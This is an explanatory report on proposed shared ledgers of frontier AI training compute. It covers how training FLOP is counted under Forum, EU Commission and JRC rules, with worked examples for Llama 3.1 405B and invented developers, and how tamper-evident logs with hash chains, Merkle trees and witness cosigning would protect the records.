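# Shared ledgers of frontier AI training compute, and what would make developers adopt them

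## What a shared ledger of training compute would record, and for whom

A shared ledger of training compute is a proposed record of how much computing power was used to train each of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the largest scale of the day, would enter the figures in a form that outsiders could check. The ledger would be tamper-evident, meaning that anyone could detect a later change to an entry, even if nothing prevented the change. It could be a blockchain or a well-protected database at an industry body or a government office. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the computing capacity of five leading frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

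### Training runs and their compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. A training run sets these weights. Software passes data through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. A frontier training run often occupies thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume training from that point.

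Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model, not the number performed per second. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. The total grows with the size of the network, the amount of data and the number of passes through that data.

People outside a company care about this number because it roughly indicates what the model can do. General-purpose models improve fairly predictably as developers apply more compute, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the compute behind frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade. But two models with the same FLOP total can differ a good deal in capability. Better algorithms extract more from the same number of operations, and some specialised systems perform impressively with very little compute.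 Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that training techniques differ in how much capability they yield per operation, with reasoning training (a later stage that teaches a model to work through problems at length) as the main example.

Governments attach duties to training compute totals for practical reasons. A developer can estimate the total before a run begins, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Compute is also physical, and Sastry and colleagues point out that large clusters of chips are hard to hide, that suppliers can refuse access to them, and that a handful of firms dominate key steps of their production. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a law firm's review, notes that several regulations now use FLOP totals to define categories of model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends a limited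 version of this practice, in which a high total should trigger notification and closer scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny should help decide which safeguards the model needs. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the industry, takes a similar position and treats compute as a useful proxy until direct measures of capability mature.

### Where the idea comes from

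The case for checkable compute figures began with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), written after a workshop in April 2019. It urged AI companies to go beyond publishing principles and make claims that others could test against evidence, including claims about computing power. Research papers often stated how much compute a model had used, but there was no standard method for measuring it, so readers could not easily compare or confirm the figures. The paper recommended that one or more laboratories measure the compute of a single project in great detail and report whether the method could be used more widely. It did not call for uniformly comprehensive reporting, because the accounting would cost money and its usefulness was still uncertain. It also left open who should see the results.

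The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argued for a compute accounting standard, by analogy with financial accounting. Common accounting principles let a firm combine its accounts at several banks into one set of books, which investors and lenders can compare with those of other firms. Compute has no equivalent, although many large companies already log their use of it by project and cloud providers offer customers tools to track theirs. CSET wanted standards bodies such as NIST and ISO to work with these companies on a common method. If CSET is right about the internal logs, companies already hold much of the data a ledger would need.

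A 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit focused more on enforcement. *OHGOOD*, a later plan for a body that would track AI chips, summarises the proposal as requiring chips to record snapshots of their work and developers to show that the snapshots belonged to a training run that complied with the rules. A directory of chip owners would help expose unreported runs. Sastry and colleagues then described several parts of a ledger as separate policy tools, including required reporting of training compute, an international chip registry and privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads.

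### One entry, field by field

Suppose a company, Developer A, has completed a training run on 50,000 chips over 90 days. The details below are invented. Brundage and colleagues left open who would have access, and the right-hand column gives one plausible answer.

| Field | What the entry might hold | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company's legal name | Everyone |
| Run identifier | A serial number, with links to any earlier runs that this one built on | Everyone |
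| Dates | 1 March to 29 May 2026 | Regulator at once; everyone after the model's release |
| Chips | 50,000, converted to one reference chip, with types and locations | Regulator and auditor |
| Chip-hours | 108 million | Regulator and auditor |
| Training compute | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Exact figure for the regulator and auditor; a range for everyone |
| Commitments | Fingerprints of the training code and of each checkpoint | Fingerprints for everyone; samples of the files for the auditor |
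| Auditor's signature | A digital signature, with a note of what the auditor checked | Everyone |

The middle rows can be checked against one another. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so 50,000 chips running continuously for 90 days give 108 million chip-hours. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An auditor can divide the FLOP total by the chip-hours, and if the result is a speed the hardware cannot reach, something in the entry is wrong. Deciding what belongs in the FLOP total is harder. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would have developers count all the compute they used upstream of the final system, which is why the run identifier needs links to earlier runs.

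The same division explains why some rows stay closed. Anyone who could see both the exact FLOP total and the chip-hours could work out how efficiently Developer A uses its hardware, which a competitor would like to know. Dates can reveal a planned launch. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists expected dates, expected FLOP and a description of the training data as information companies could share before a run, either publicly or only with trusted partners. For compute allocation, the wider question of how a company divides its computing power among different uses, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) distinguishes between a detailed log of every workload, with its user, chip type and time window, which the company keeps, and a summary of the totals, which it publishes.

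The most technical part of a ledger entry is the commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that ties a developer to a specific piece of data without revealing it. A developer computes the fingerprint from a checkpoint and posts it. If an auditor later asks for the checkpoint, the developer hands it over and the auditor recomputes the fingerprint. A mismatch shows that the checkpoint is not the one the developer committed to. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the verifier receive only signed fingerprints while the developer keeps the underlying evidence. The verifier can later demand that a random part of that evidence go into a secure environment for checking. In the research design *SciCheck* (2026), a scientist posts a full specification of a run to a tamper-evident ledger before training starts, then adds a fingerprint of the checkpoints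 from each pass through the data. A checker re-runs randomly chosen segments of the training to see whether they produce the checkpoints the scientist claimed.

### Registries, notifications and audits

Several existing or proposed instruments resemble a ledger. A registry lists holdings, such as which company owns which chips, but not what those chips computed. A notification goes to one recipient at one moment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a notification scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would verify the notice before granting access. The scheme could work well, but other parties would have to trust the recipient's account of the notice, whereas a ledger would let them look at the entry, or at least its fingerprint.

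A ledger cannot replace an audit, in which an examiner judges whether a claim is true. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own training ledger, which chains entries by fingerprint so that later tampering is detectable. The chain establishes that the recorded evidence is intact, but not that the computation behind it ran correctly. The ledger preserves a false figure as securely as a true one, which is why the sample entry ends with an auditor's signature.

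The ledger also cannot expose a run that its developer never entered. As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggested that an auditor might notice that an organisation has more computing power than it reports for a project, and ask how the rest was used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) extends this idea to all of a developer's computing power. To prove that it has trained no model above some FLOP threshold, a developer would account for workloads that add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

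### The readers

Regulators have the most obvious use for the ledger. They could identify models trained with more compute than a legal threshold, order tests of those models, and compare each entry with what the developer reported to them separately. After an accident, they could trace which training run produced the model involved.

Rival developers would read the ledger to check whether the others were keeping their commitments. Brundage and colleagues imagined an AI developer asking whether it can verify that its competitors will follow good practice rather than cut corners. The question became more pressing in late 2026. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers adopt common limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a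 set milestone. The limits would be based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other measurements. A compute ledger would give each company another way to check whether a competitor had gone ahead with a larger training run. A less welcome use of the same entry would be to work out how much the company had to spend to catch up.

Business customers are one kind of downstream user, meaning anyone who relies on a developer's model or claims without having trained the model. Most downstream users would learn little from a FLOP total. Checkpoint fingerprints are more useful, because a customer wants to know that the model it pays for is the one that passed the safety tests and not a cheaper substitute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how to check this by taking fingerprints of the weights at training, evaluation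 and deployment and confirming that they match. It estimates that a working version on secure hardware is one to four years away.

Insurers might also use the ledger, though this is more speculative. An underwriter offering cover against harm from an AI system might ask for the ledger entry, but training compute is a weak guide to how often a model fails at a particular job. The auditor's note and the link to test results would probably be more useful.

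Other states would use the ledger to check for cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether each state can determine that the others are complying. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that verification could also deter violations and let a compliant state demonstrate its good faith. But a foreign government has little reason to trust a company's entry or an auditor it did not choose, so it would need stronger evidence than the ledger's other readers.

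Outside researchers currently have to estimate how much compute developers use. Epoch AI does this for the five large developers, but ownership figures alone are not enough, because some developers rent most of their capacity, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. Financial filings provide only some of the missing information. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and less than a third of that on serving customers. The company did not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving, and a dollar figure does not convert neatly into FLOP. With a ledger, researchers could study how compute relates to capability or energy use without first having to estimate the compute.

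### The position in December 2026

Searches of the web, research preprints and the news found no working ledger shared among frontier developers as of December 2026, though they could have missed a private arrangement. They did find proposals, prototypes and disclosures by individual companies.

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports the main figure, which is that 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work in one week of July. In December Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, remarking that laboratories rarely share such data. Each company chose what to disclose and when, and the disclosures do not form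 a common record.

*Training Witnesses* (2026), a prototype, lets users stream a training run to a public website that checks it using little compute. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes that publicly funded computing clusters start a shared observatory, using the power and temperature readings that chips already produce. The policy proposal closest to a shared ledger is Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), under which companies would regularly report what share of their compute goes to each use, subject to outside audit. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the tools for verifying an international agreement are not ready to deploy.

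Technical immaturity is only part of the explanation, since companies could share signed FLOP totals with today's software. They also have secrets to protect. In October, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text of reports. Every entry in a ledger would raise the same dispute. The ledger would have at least thousands of readers, but a handful of companies would have to build it, staff it and accept the risk of leaks. Do those companies have enough reason to do so, and if not, could the readers pay them or require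 them to?

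## Counting the compute of one training run

A developer can calculate the FLOP total in a ledger entry from the model's design or from the chips that trained it. Both calculations are short. Most of the disagreement is over which operations to count, and that choice can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold.

### Two formulas

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token in the training data, the network runs a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per weight per token. Engineers usually call the weights parameters, so the formula reads:

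> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula suits a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. The formula also leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. That compute grows with the length of the text.

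The hardware formula, which produced the total in Developer A's sample entry, needs no knowledge of the model's design:

> training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, published *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study of both methods by four experts that has the same title as the 2024 paper on the subject. The JRC study puts utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. Chips run below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish.

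Peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 chip performs close to 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, so an auditor who assumes the wrong format can be off by a factor of two. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* both count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

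### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is no longer a frontier model, but it is unusually well documented. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The JRC study reaches the same figure. A more detailed calculation that accounts for text length gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The difference is only about 6%, even though about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens.

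Meta reported using 30.84 million H100 chip-hours. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, those chips could have performed at most 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Meta also reported utilisation of roughly 40%, which reduces the total to 4.4 × 10²⁵, about 16% above the result of the first formula. The European Commission assumes 50% utilisation for another model trained on H100s. Assuming 50% here would give 5.5 × 10²⁵, which is 45% too high if the first formula is right.

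The chip-hours may include later stages of training, or time when the chips were restarting or idle. Hardware faults explain little of the gap, since the JRC study cites an estimate that failures every three hours reduced Llama 3's utilisation by only about 1%. Chip-hours set only an upper limit on the compute used, so for a closer estimate an auditor depends on a utilisation figure that the developer supplies.

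Gaps of this size are common. Across 23 models with both hardware-based and model-based estimates, the JRC's experts found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both and that regulators compare the geometric mean with the threshold (an annex to the study gives the harmonic mean instead, which makes little difference). But averaging could let a developer with one low estimate avoid duties that the other would trigger. If the hardware estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the model-based one is 0.8 × 10²⁵, their geometric mean is 0.98 × 10²⁵, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A ledger should therefore keep both figures and leave the averaging to its readers.

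The Frontier Model Forum considers the model-based formula more precise and often preferable, with chip time useful for a first assessment. The JRC's experts favour chip time for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and does not reveal the model's size or the amount of training data, which are also strong advantages for a shared ledger. However, chip time cannot show how much compute went to each technique, which an auditor must know if the rules exclude some techniques.

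### What belongs in the total

Three sets of rules count the compute of a training run differently. The Forum's 2024 brief represents the industry's view. The European Commission's guidelines explain how it will apply the AI Act. They are not legally binding, as its *General FAQ* states, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, proposes seven principles, including an upstream rule that, taken literally, is by far the broadest.

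Developers often start training runs that they later abandon. The Frontier Model Forum leaves these out because the final model does not explicitly include anything from them. The European Commission reaches nearly the same result by excluding compute, such as that used for exploratory research, that improved the model only through lessons people learned. Under the upstream rule, whether abandoned runs count depends on whether a lesson is an input. Excluding them keeps the figure tied to one model, but it can also mislead, because a developer that doubles its spending on experiments and finds a way to halve the final run will report less compute than before.

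The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. To save memory, training software often discards some of them and calculates them again, which is called recomputation. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight, an increase of a third. The Forum and the Commission both exclude these extra operations, which save memory without improving the model, but a literal upstream rule would include them. Developers using the hardware method have to check whether their utilisation figure includes recomputation, because a chip is just as busy repeating a calculation as doing it the first time.

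Synthetic data, training material produced by another model, is more contentious. The European Commission counts the forward passes that generate it, even for material the developer discards. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The Forum's brief does not mention synthetic data.

The JRC study recommended leaving out synthetic data that other models could reuse. It reasonably argued that such data resembles an ordinary dataset, that outsiders would struggle to audit it, and that a company making its own would have to report more compute than one that bought the same data. But a recital of the AI Act names synthetic data generation as part of the total, as the study acknowledges, and the Commission followed the recital. The Commission exempts public data, so a developer has an odd incentive to shrink its total by publishing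 its dataset, though few are likely to do so if rivals would benefit.

In distillation, a model learns to imitate the outputs of another, often larger, model called the teacher. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, although its rule on synthetic data would still cover private training text that the teacher generates. The Forum's brief does not address teachers, while a literal upstream rule would count their training in full. One teacher may help train a dozen models, and adding its compute to each would count the same operations a dozen times. But if the teacher's compute is left out, the student's total does not reflect the abilities it inherits. Listing the teacher's run separately and linking to it, as in the sample entry for Developer A, would avoid both problems.

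In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring system rates the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. The standard formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, misses the forward passes that produce the attempts if the developer counts only the tokens it trained on. These passes can make up most of the total compute. According to the JRC study, AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on it. The study would count the compute used to produce attempts because the attempts depend on the model's state at that moment.

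The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This appears to include the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but the rule excludes the training of the reward models that score them. The Forum's brief does not discuss reinforcement learning, which matters more now than it did in 2024. The JRC's experts cite an estimate that roughly 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went to training after the initial run. They say they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

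Fine-tuning, a further round of training to specialise or improve a finished model, is easier to count when the original developer does it. All three sets of rules include it, and the amounts can be small. The JRC's experts guess that one form of it, training on examples of good answers, took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, or 1% of the initial run. Deciding when to stop counting is harder. The European Commission regards everything the developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release, so the total can keep growing. A ledger following this approach would have to accept additions to an entry long after the model's release. The Frontier Model Forum would limit the paperwork by having developers report only the best variant of each base model in a period such as six months.

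Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's open model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it, which is more than the threshold for a model presumed to pose systemic risk, and still be below the one-third cutoff. If the company can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk class.

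Models assembled from several others raise a similar problem. When a developer combines separately trained models and trains them further, the Forum treats them as one model and adds up all their compute. The Commission also includes the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. The JRC study suggests counting only the largest component in some cases. Ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, joined into a mixture-of-experts model, would then count as 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶. The experts concede that developers could use this rule to hide compute, but say they had seen no evidence of it.

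### One project under three sets of rules

Suppose Developer B trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. It first trains a larger teacher model for internal use, with 250 billion parameters, on 6 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates another 6 trillion tokens of private training text, most of which Developer B discards. Generating text uses only forward passes, so it requires two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training. All the figures are invented, and the last column applies the upstream rule literally, with no exemptions.

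| Part of the project | 10²⁴ FLOP | Forum, 2024 | Commission, 2025 | Upstream rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.2 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Recomputation in that run | 1.2 | Excluded | Excluded | Counted |
| A discarded run | 2.0 | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear |
| Training the teacher | 9.0 | Not addressed | Excluded | Counted |
| Text written by the teacher | 3.0 | Not addressed | Counted | Counted |
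| Reinforcement learning: attempts | 1.0 | Not addressed | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning: weight updates | 0.9 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Training the reward model | 0.1 | Not addressed | Excluded | Counted |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| **Total** | | **8.2** | **12.2** | **22.5 to 24.5** |

The highest total is about three times the lowest. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (10 in the table's units) is in the systemic-risk class. Developer B's model is below that threshold under the Forum's rules and above it under the other two sets of rules. The Forum's brief does not address some items, and its total here assumes they are excluded. Including all of them would raise the total to 21.3.

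The JRC's experts would get 9.2, because they count the attempts in reinforcement learning but leave out the teacher's text. One decision about synthetic data would therefore determine whether Developer B has the extra duties.

The Commission's guidelines accept any method that the developer honestly judges accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If Developer B reported 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the permitted margin would extend to 12.35 × 10²⁴, which includes the true total of 12.2 × 10²⁴. The developer must document its assumptions, but a model this close to the threshold could be reported on either side of it without anyone breaking the rules. The JRC study would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them.

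It makes sense for a ledger to record the compute used in each part of the project separately, with a note of how the developer estimated it. Readers could then apply whichever rules they needed, and old entries would still be useful if the law changed. Like the exact total, the breakdown would probably have to stay with the regulator and the auditor.

### When the count is due

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. The JRC study tries to identify when a developer can be said to know this. Developers may start planning for the chips 3 to 12 months before training, when the total compute is still very uncertain. The model's design takes shape one to three months before training, and small experiments in the final weeks improve the estimate. By the time the developer commits its chips to the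 main run, it has a settled plan and a good idea of the total, but has not yet used most of the compute.

The study recommends that moment for the first notice, but its main text puts the date at most two weeks before training and its summary puts it three to four weeks before. The summary also calls for a fuller report when training ends and another when the model is final. The first notice would cover the number and type of chips, expected utilisation, the method of estimation, and the shortest and longest likely duration. The study raises the concern that this arrangement will not suit developers who train a model continuously, with no obvious start or finish. For them, it proposes tying the notice to the decision to adopt a training plan that is expected to cross the threshold within a set period.

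The European Commission adopted a similar approach. It says developers should estimate the total compute before the main run begins, and those who expect to stay below the threshold should keep monitoring in case they cross it later. In their notices, developers give the total to two significant figures and describe how they reached it. They could likewise enter a forecast in a shared ledger and add the final count later. An auditor could start by examining any large difference between the two.

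### Compute as a proxy for capability

Even an accurate count of training compute might be a poor measure of what a model can do. When the EU drafted the AI Act, the initial training run accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and Epoch AI considers total training compute a reasonable proxy for capability at that time. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which many rules count only partially or not at all. Better counting could solve part of this problem.

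A count of training compute would not help with techniques that achieve a lot with very little compute. The JRC study describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Models can also improve by working longer on each answer, which adds nothing to training compute. The researcher Sara Hooker has argued on similar grounds that the link between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, and that small models often outperform larger ones.

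Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points and give the threshold a limited role. The 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes using a high compute total only to trigger closer scrutiny. It recommends that regulators update the threshold as the technology changes and supplement it with other measures. The AI Act works roughly this way, because the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below 10²⁵ FLOP. The JRC's experts would use the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year.

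They also argue that efficient techniques tend to work at every scale, and that companies have generally used the compute they saved to train larger models, so the biggest runs should continue to produce many of the most capable systems. That would change if developers kept the same base models and improved them mainly through additional training that uses little compute. The experts saw no sign of this in 2025, but they accept that it would make compute thresholds ineffective as an early warning.

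The reply is convincing for a regulator deciding which models to examine first, but it offers much less to customers and insurers.

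## Making the record tamper-evident

After a developer enters its compute figures, nobody should be able to change them without being detected. The developer may want to lower a total that has become awkward, and the ledger's operator may be willing to help or may face government pressure to do so. In an ordinary database, an administrator can overwrite a row without a trace. A tamper-evident ledger gives outsiders a fingerprint of the whole record, and if anyone later changes an entry, the record no longer matches that fingerprint.

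### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a single number or a terabyte of weights. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of the input gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a SHA-256 hash, so a hash can serve as a fingerprint of the data.

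Suppose a ledger holds four entries, one each from Developers A, B, C and D. Developer B's entry reports a total of 1.22 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the European Commission's rules. Someone later changes this to 0.95 × 10²⁵, just below the EU's threshold.

The simplest protection is a hash chain. The operator joins each new entry to the previous hash and hashes the two together:

> new link = hash(previous link, new entry)

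The table shows the chain before and after the change. The values are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Link | Computed from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 1 | 5e0c | 5e0c |
| 2 | Link 1 and entry 2 | b71a | 20f4 |
| 3 | Link 2 and entry 3 | 94d3 | e86b |
| 4 | Link 3 and entry 4 | 0c6f | 7a15 |

Every link from the second onwards now differs from the original. A rival that saved the old fourth link, 0c6f, will notice the change as soon as it recalculates the chain. But if nobody outside the operator saved that link, the operator can recalculate the later links in a fraction of a second and present a chain that looks intact. The protection therefore depends on copies of the latest link being kept where the operator cannot reach them.

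A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs instead. F1 to F4 are the hashes of the four entries. F12 is the hash of F1 and F2 joined together, F34 is the hash of F3 and F4, and the root is the hash of F12 and F34.

```
            Root
          /      \
       F12        F34
      /   \      /   \
    F1     F2  F3     F4
```

Changing entry 2 changes F2, F12 and the root. F1, F3, F4 and F34 stay the same, so an auditor who has the old and new hashes can follow the mismatches down the tree to the altered entry. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, requires one marker to be added to an entry before hashing and a different marker to a pair of hashes. This stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

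### Inclusion and consistency proofs

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the ledger. To check Developer B's entry, a customer needs the entry, the root and two other hashes, F1 and F34. The customer hashes the entry to get F2, combines it with F1 to get F12, and combines that with F34. If the result equals the root, the ledger contains exactly the entry the customer has. The customer never sees the other three entries.

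In a Merkle tree, each doubling of the ledger adds one hash to the proof that an entry is included. For a ledger of 2²⁰ (about a million) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. With a hash chain, a reader checking an old entry must recalculate every later link. The tree also saves storage, because someone who wants to check any of a billion files can keep one root hash instead of a billion hashes (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020).

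A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the ledger contains everything in an older version, unaltered and in the same order. Say a regulator saved the root, the hash of F12 and F3, when the ledger had only three entries. The operator sends the regulator F12, F3 and F4. The regulator combines F12 with F3 and checks that the result is the old root. It then combines F3 with F4 to get F34, and checks that F12 combined with F34 gives the new root. If someone had altered entry 2 in the meantime, no value of F12 would pass both checks. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof needs at most one hash more than the number of levels in the tree, so a ledger with a million entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

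A ledger of frontier training runs would be tiny by these standards. If five developers each entered 20 runs a year, it would hold 1,000 entries after a decade, and every reader could store a full set of hashes in 32 kilobytes. Readers should probably download the whole ledger, because a log cannot prove that a search has returned every matching entry, and a regulator searching for Developer B's runs could miss one. Short proofs are more useful for the evidence behind each entry, such as records of individual training steps, which could number in the millions.

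### Split views and witnesses

An operator can still cheat by keeping two ledgers. It might show the regulator a ledger in which Developer B reports 1.22 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and show everyone else one in which Developer B reports 0.95 × 10²⁵. Each ledger has its own root, and all its proofs verify against that root. Engineers call this a split view, or equivocation. Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving log could do this, and leave the remedy outside their specification. A split view may also arise without the operator's knowledge. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) notes that an attacker who steals an operator's signing keys can show false logs to chosen victims.

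The defence begins with a signed summary containing the ledger's name, the number of entries, the current root and the operator's digital signature. (Engineers call it a checkpoint, but it is unrelated to a model's checkpoints.) The technical specification *tlog cosignature* gives an example that summarises a log of 20,852,163 entries in only a few lines. If two signed summaries have the same number of entries but different roots, the operator has shown a split view. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) points out that the signatures also identify who is to blame.

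Readers could compare summaries to check whether the operator has shown them different versions of the record. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, calls such a split permanent and easy to detect. Once an operator has shown two readers different versions, it must prevent them from ever comparing summaries. But *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) argues that direct communication among readers is hard to set up and does not scale. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, found that sharing summaries can identify a dishonest log, but that the log can still deceive the monitor, the party that examines the entries.

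It is more dependable to have witnesses, independent parties that countersign the summaries. A witness keeps the last summary it signed. When the ledger grows, the operator sends the witness a new summary and a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the proof connects the new summary to the last one. Readers reject any summary without enough witness signatures. A witness needs very little storage, and developers need not trust it with their secrets because it doesn't have to see the entries. *Think Global, Act Local* claims that its version of this scheme can prevent split views, whereas comparing summaries only detects them afterwards.

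Requiring signatures from most of the witnesses makes it harder for two conflicting versions of a record to be accepted. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a small service for looking up people's encryption keys, whose users require signatures from two of three witnesses. Two conflicting versions would need four signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both. However, Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the service and one of the witnesses. If Geomys cheated in both roles, the other two witnesses could each sign a different version in good faith. This risk hardly matters in a demonstration, but in a compute ledger the signature of the operator's own witness should not count.

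Requiring signatures from only three of the ten witnesses is weaker, because two separate groups of three could sign conflicting versions without any witness breaking the rules. Valsorda solves this by giving monitors signatures from at least eight of the ten, since any eight must share a member with any three. In his first version, he overlooked that the operator could hide recent entries from monitors by sending them an old summary with valid signatures. Checking the dates on the witnesses' signatures prevents this.

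Witnesses also need to be independent of one another. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 dedicated witness devices held by trusted custodians around the world, but acknowledges that one team, Google's TrustFabric, is behind the network. If Google DeepMind joined a compute ledger, the ledger would need other witnesses. Rival developers, regulators from several countries and a university or two would make a reasonable group, since they have little incentive to cover for the same company.

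### Three ways to run the ledger

A single operator with outside witnesses is the easiest design to build and run. Valsorda added proofs, privacy protection and witnesses to an existing service in fewer than 500 lines of code, and collecting the signatures takes less than a second. The main weakness is that one organisation can refuse an entry or go offline. Receipts partly solve the first problem. In the system that Laurie and colleagues specify, a log returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate. If the operator cannot later prove that the certificate is in the log, the timestamp is evidence against the operator. A developer whose entry had disappeared could use a receipt in the same way, but would have no receipt if the operator had rejected the entry outright.

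In a permissioned blockchain, a fixed group of approved members each keep a copy of the ledger and must agree on every addition. The developers could be the members. Such systems generally need 3f + 1 members to tolerate f dishonest or faulty ones, so five developers could tolerate one such member, and tolerating two would take seven. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* attributes this requirement to equivocation, in which a member tells different members different things. The same paper proposes having more than 3,000 participants check each entry, so that even 1,000 of them acting together could not rewrite the record, which is far more protection than a handful of AI companies could offer.

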